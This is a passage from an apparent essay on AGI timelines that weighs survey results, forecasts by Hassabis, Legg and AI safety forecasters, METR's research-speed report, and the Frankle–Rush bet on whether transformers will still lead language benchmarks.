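In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Most respondents were academics. People who believe a mechanism is missing sometimes cite this figure, but it is weak evidence about attention. The question did not specify what was missing or cover how long a new approach would take to arrive. Respondents could also count reasoning models, then only a few months old, as either a current approach or a new one. In the timing example, their answers bear on *q* but not on the chance of finding the mechanism in time.

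Demis Hassabis presumably had a high *q*, yet his forecast is short. In December 2025 he said he suspected that AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he expects AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, and that his estimate keeps getting nearer. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him, has a lower bar that he calls "minimal AGI". The news site Digg reported that on 25 November 2026 he gave a provisional 65% chance of reaching it before 2028. Forecasts this short leave little time to invent and scale up a new kind of attention, unless the invention is already under way. Both men work for a company that sells AI, so their optimism calls for some caution.

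Some people who worry about AI now make more definite forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, who now thinks that AI systems will start improving themselves explosively in 2027 after all. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. The article adds that many premises of such forecasts are still hotly contested, and that most people even in the AI safety community expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks that some people are overreacting.

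These forecasters updated mainly in response to METR's report on the speed of research at Anthropic. Their forecasts respond little to laboratory tests of control. A psychologist might find this odd, but the arithmetic above partly justifies it, because a test that many models would fail anyway should not shift a forecast by much, while a change in the speed of research can.

One public bet concerns the architecture directly. On a website called "Is Attention All You Need?", Jonathan Frankle, then a scientist at the AI company MosaicML, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell University that on 1 January 2027 a transformer-like model would still hold the best results on most benchmarks of language processing. Frankle looks very likely to win, since the leading language models still appear to be transformers, though their developers publish few details and hybrids with linear attention make "transformer-like"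 a matter of judgement. His win need not count against Patel, because a transformer with an added executive controller would probably still count as transformer-like, so Frankle could win even if AGI needs the controller.
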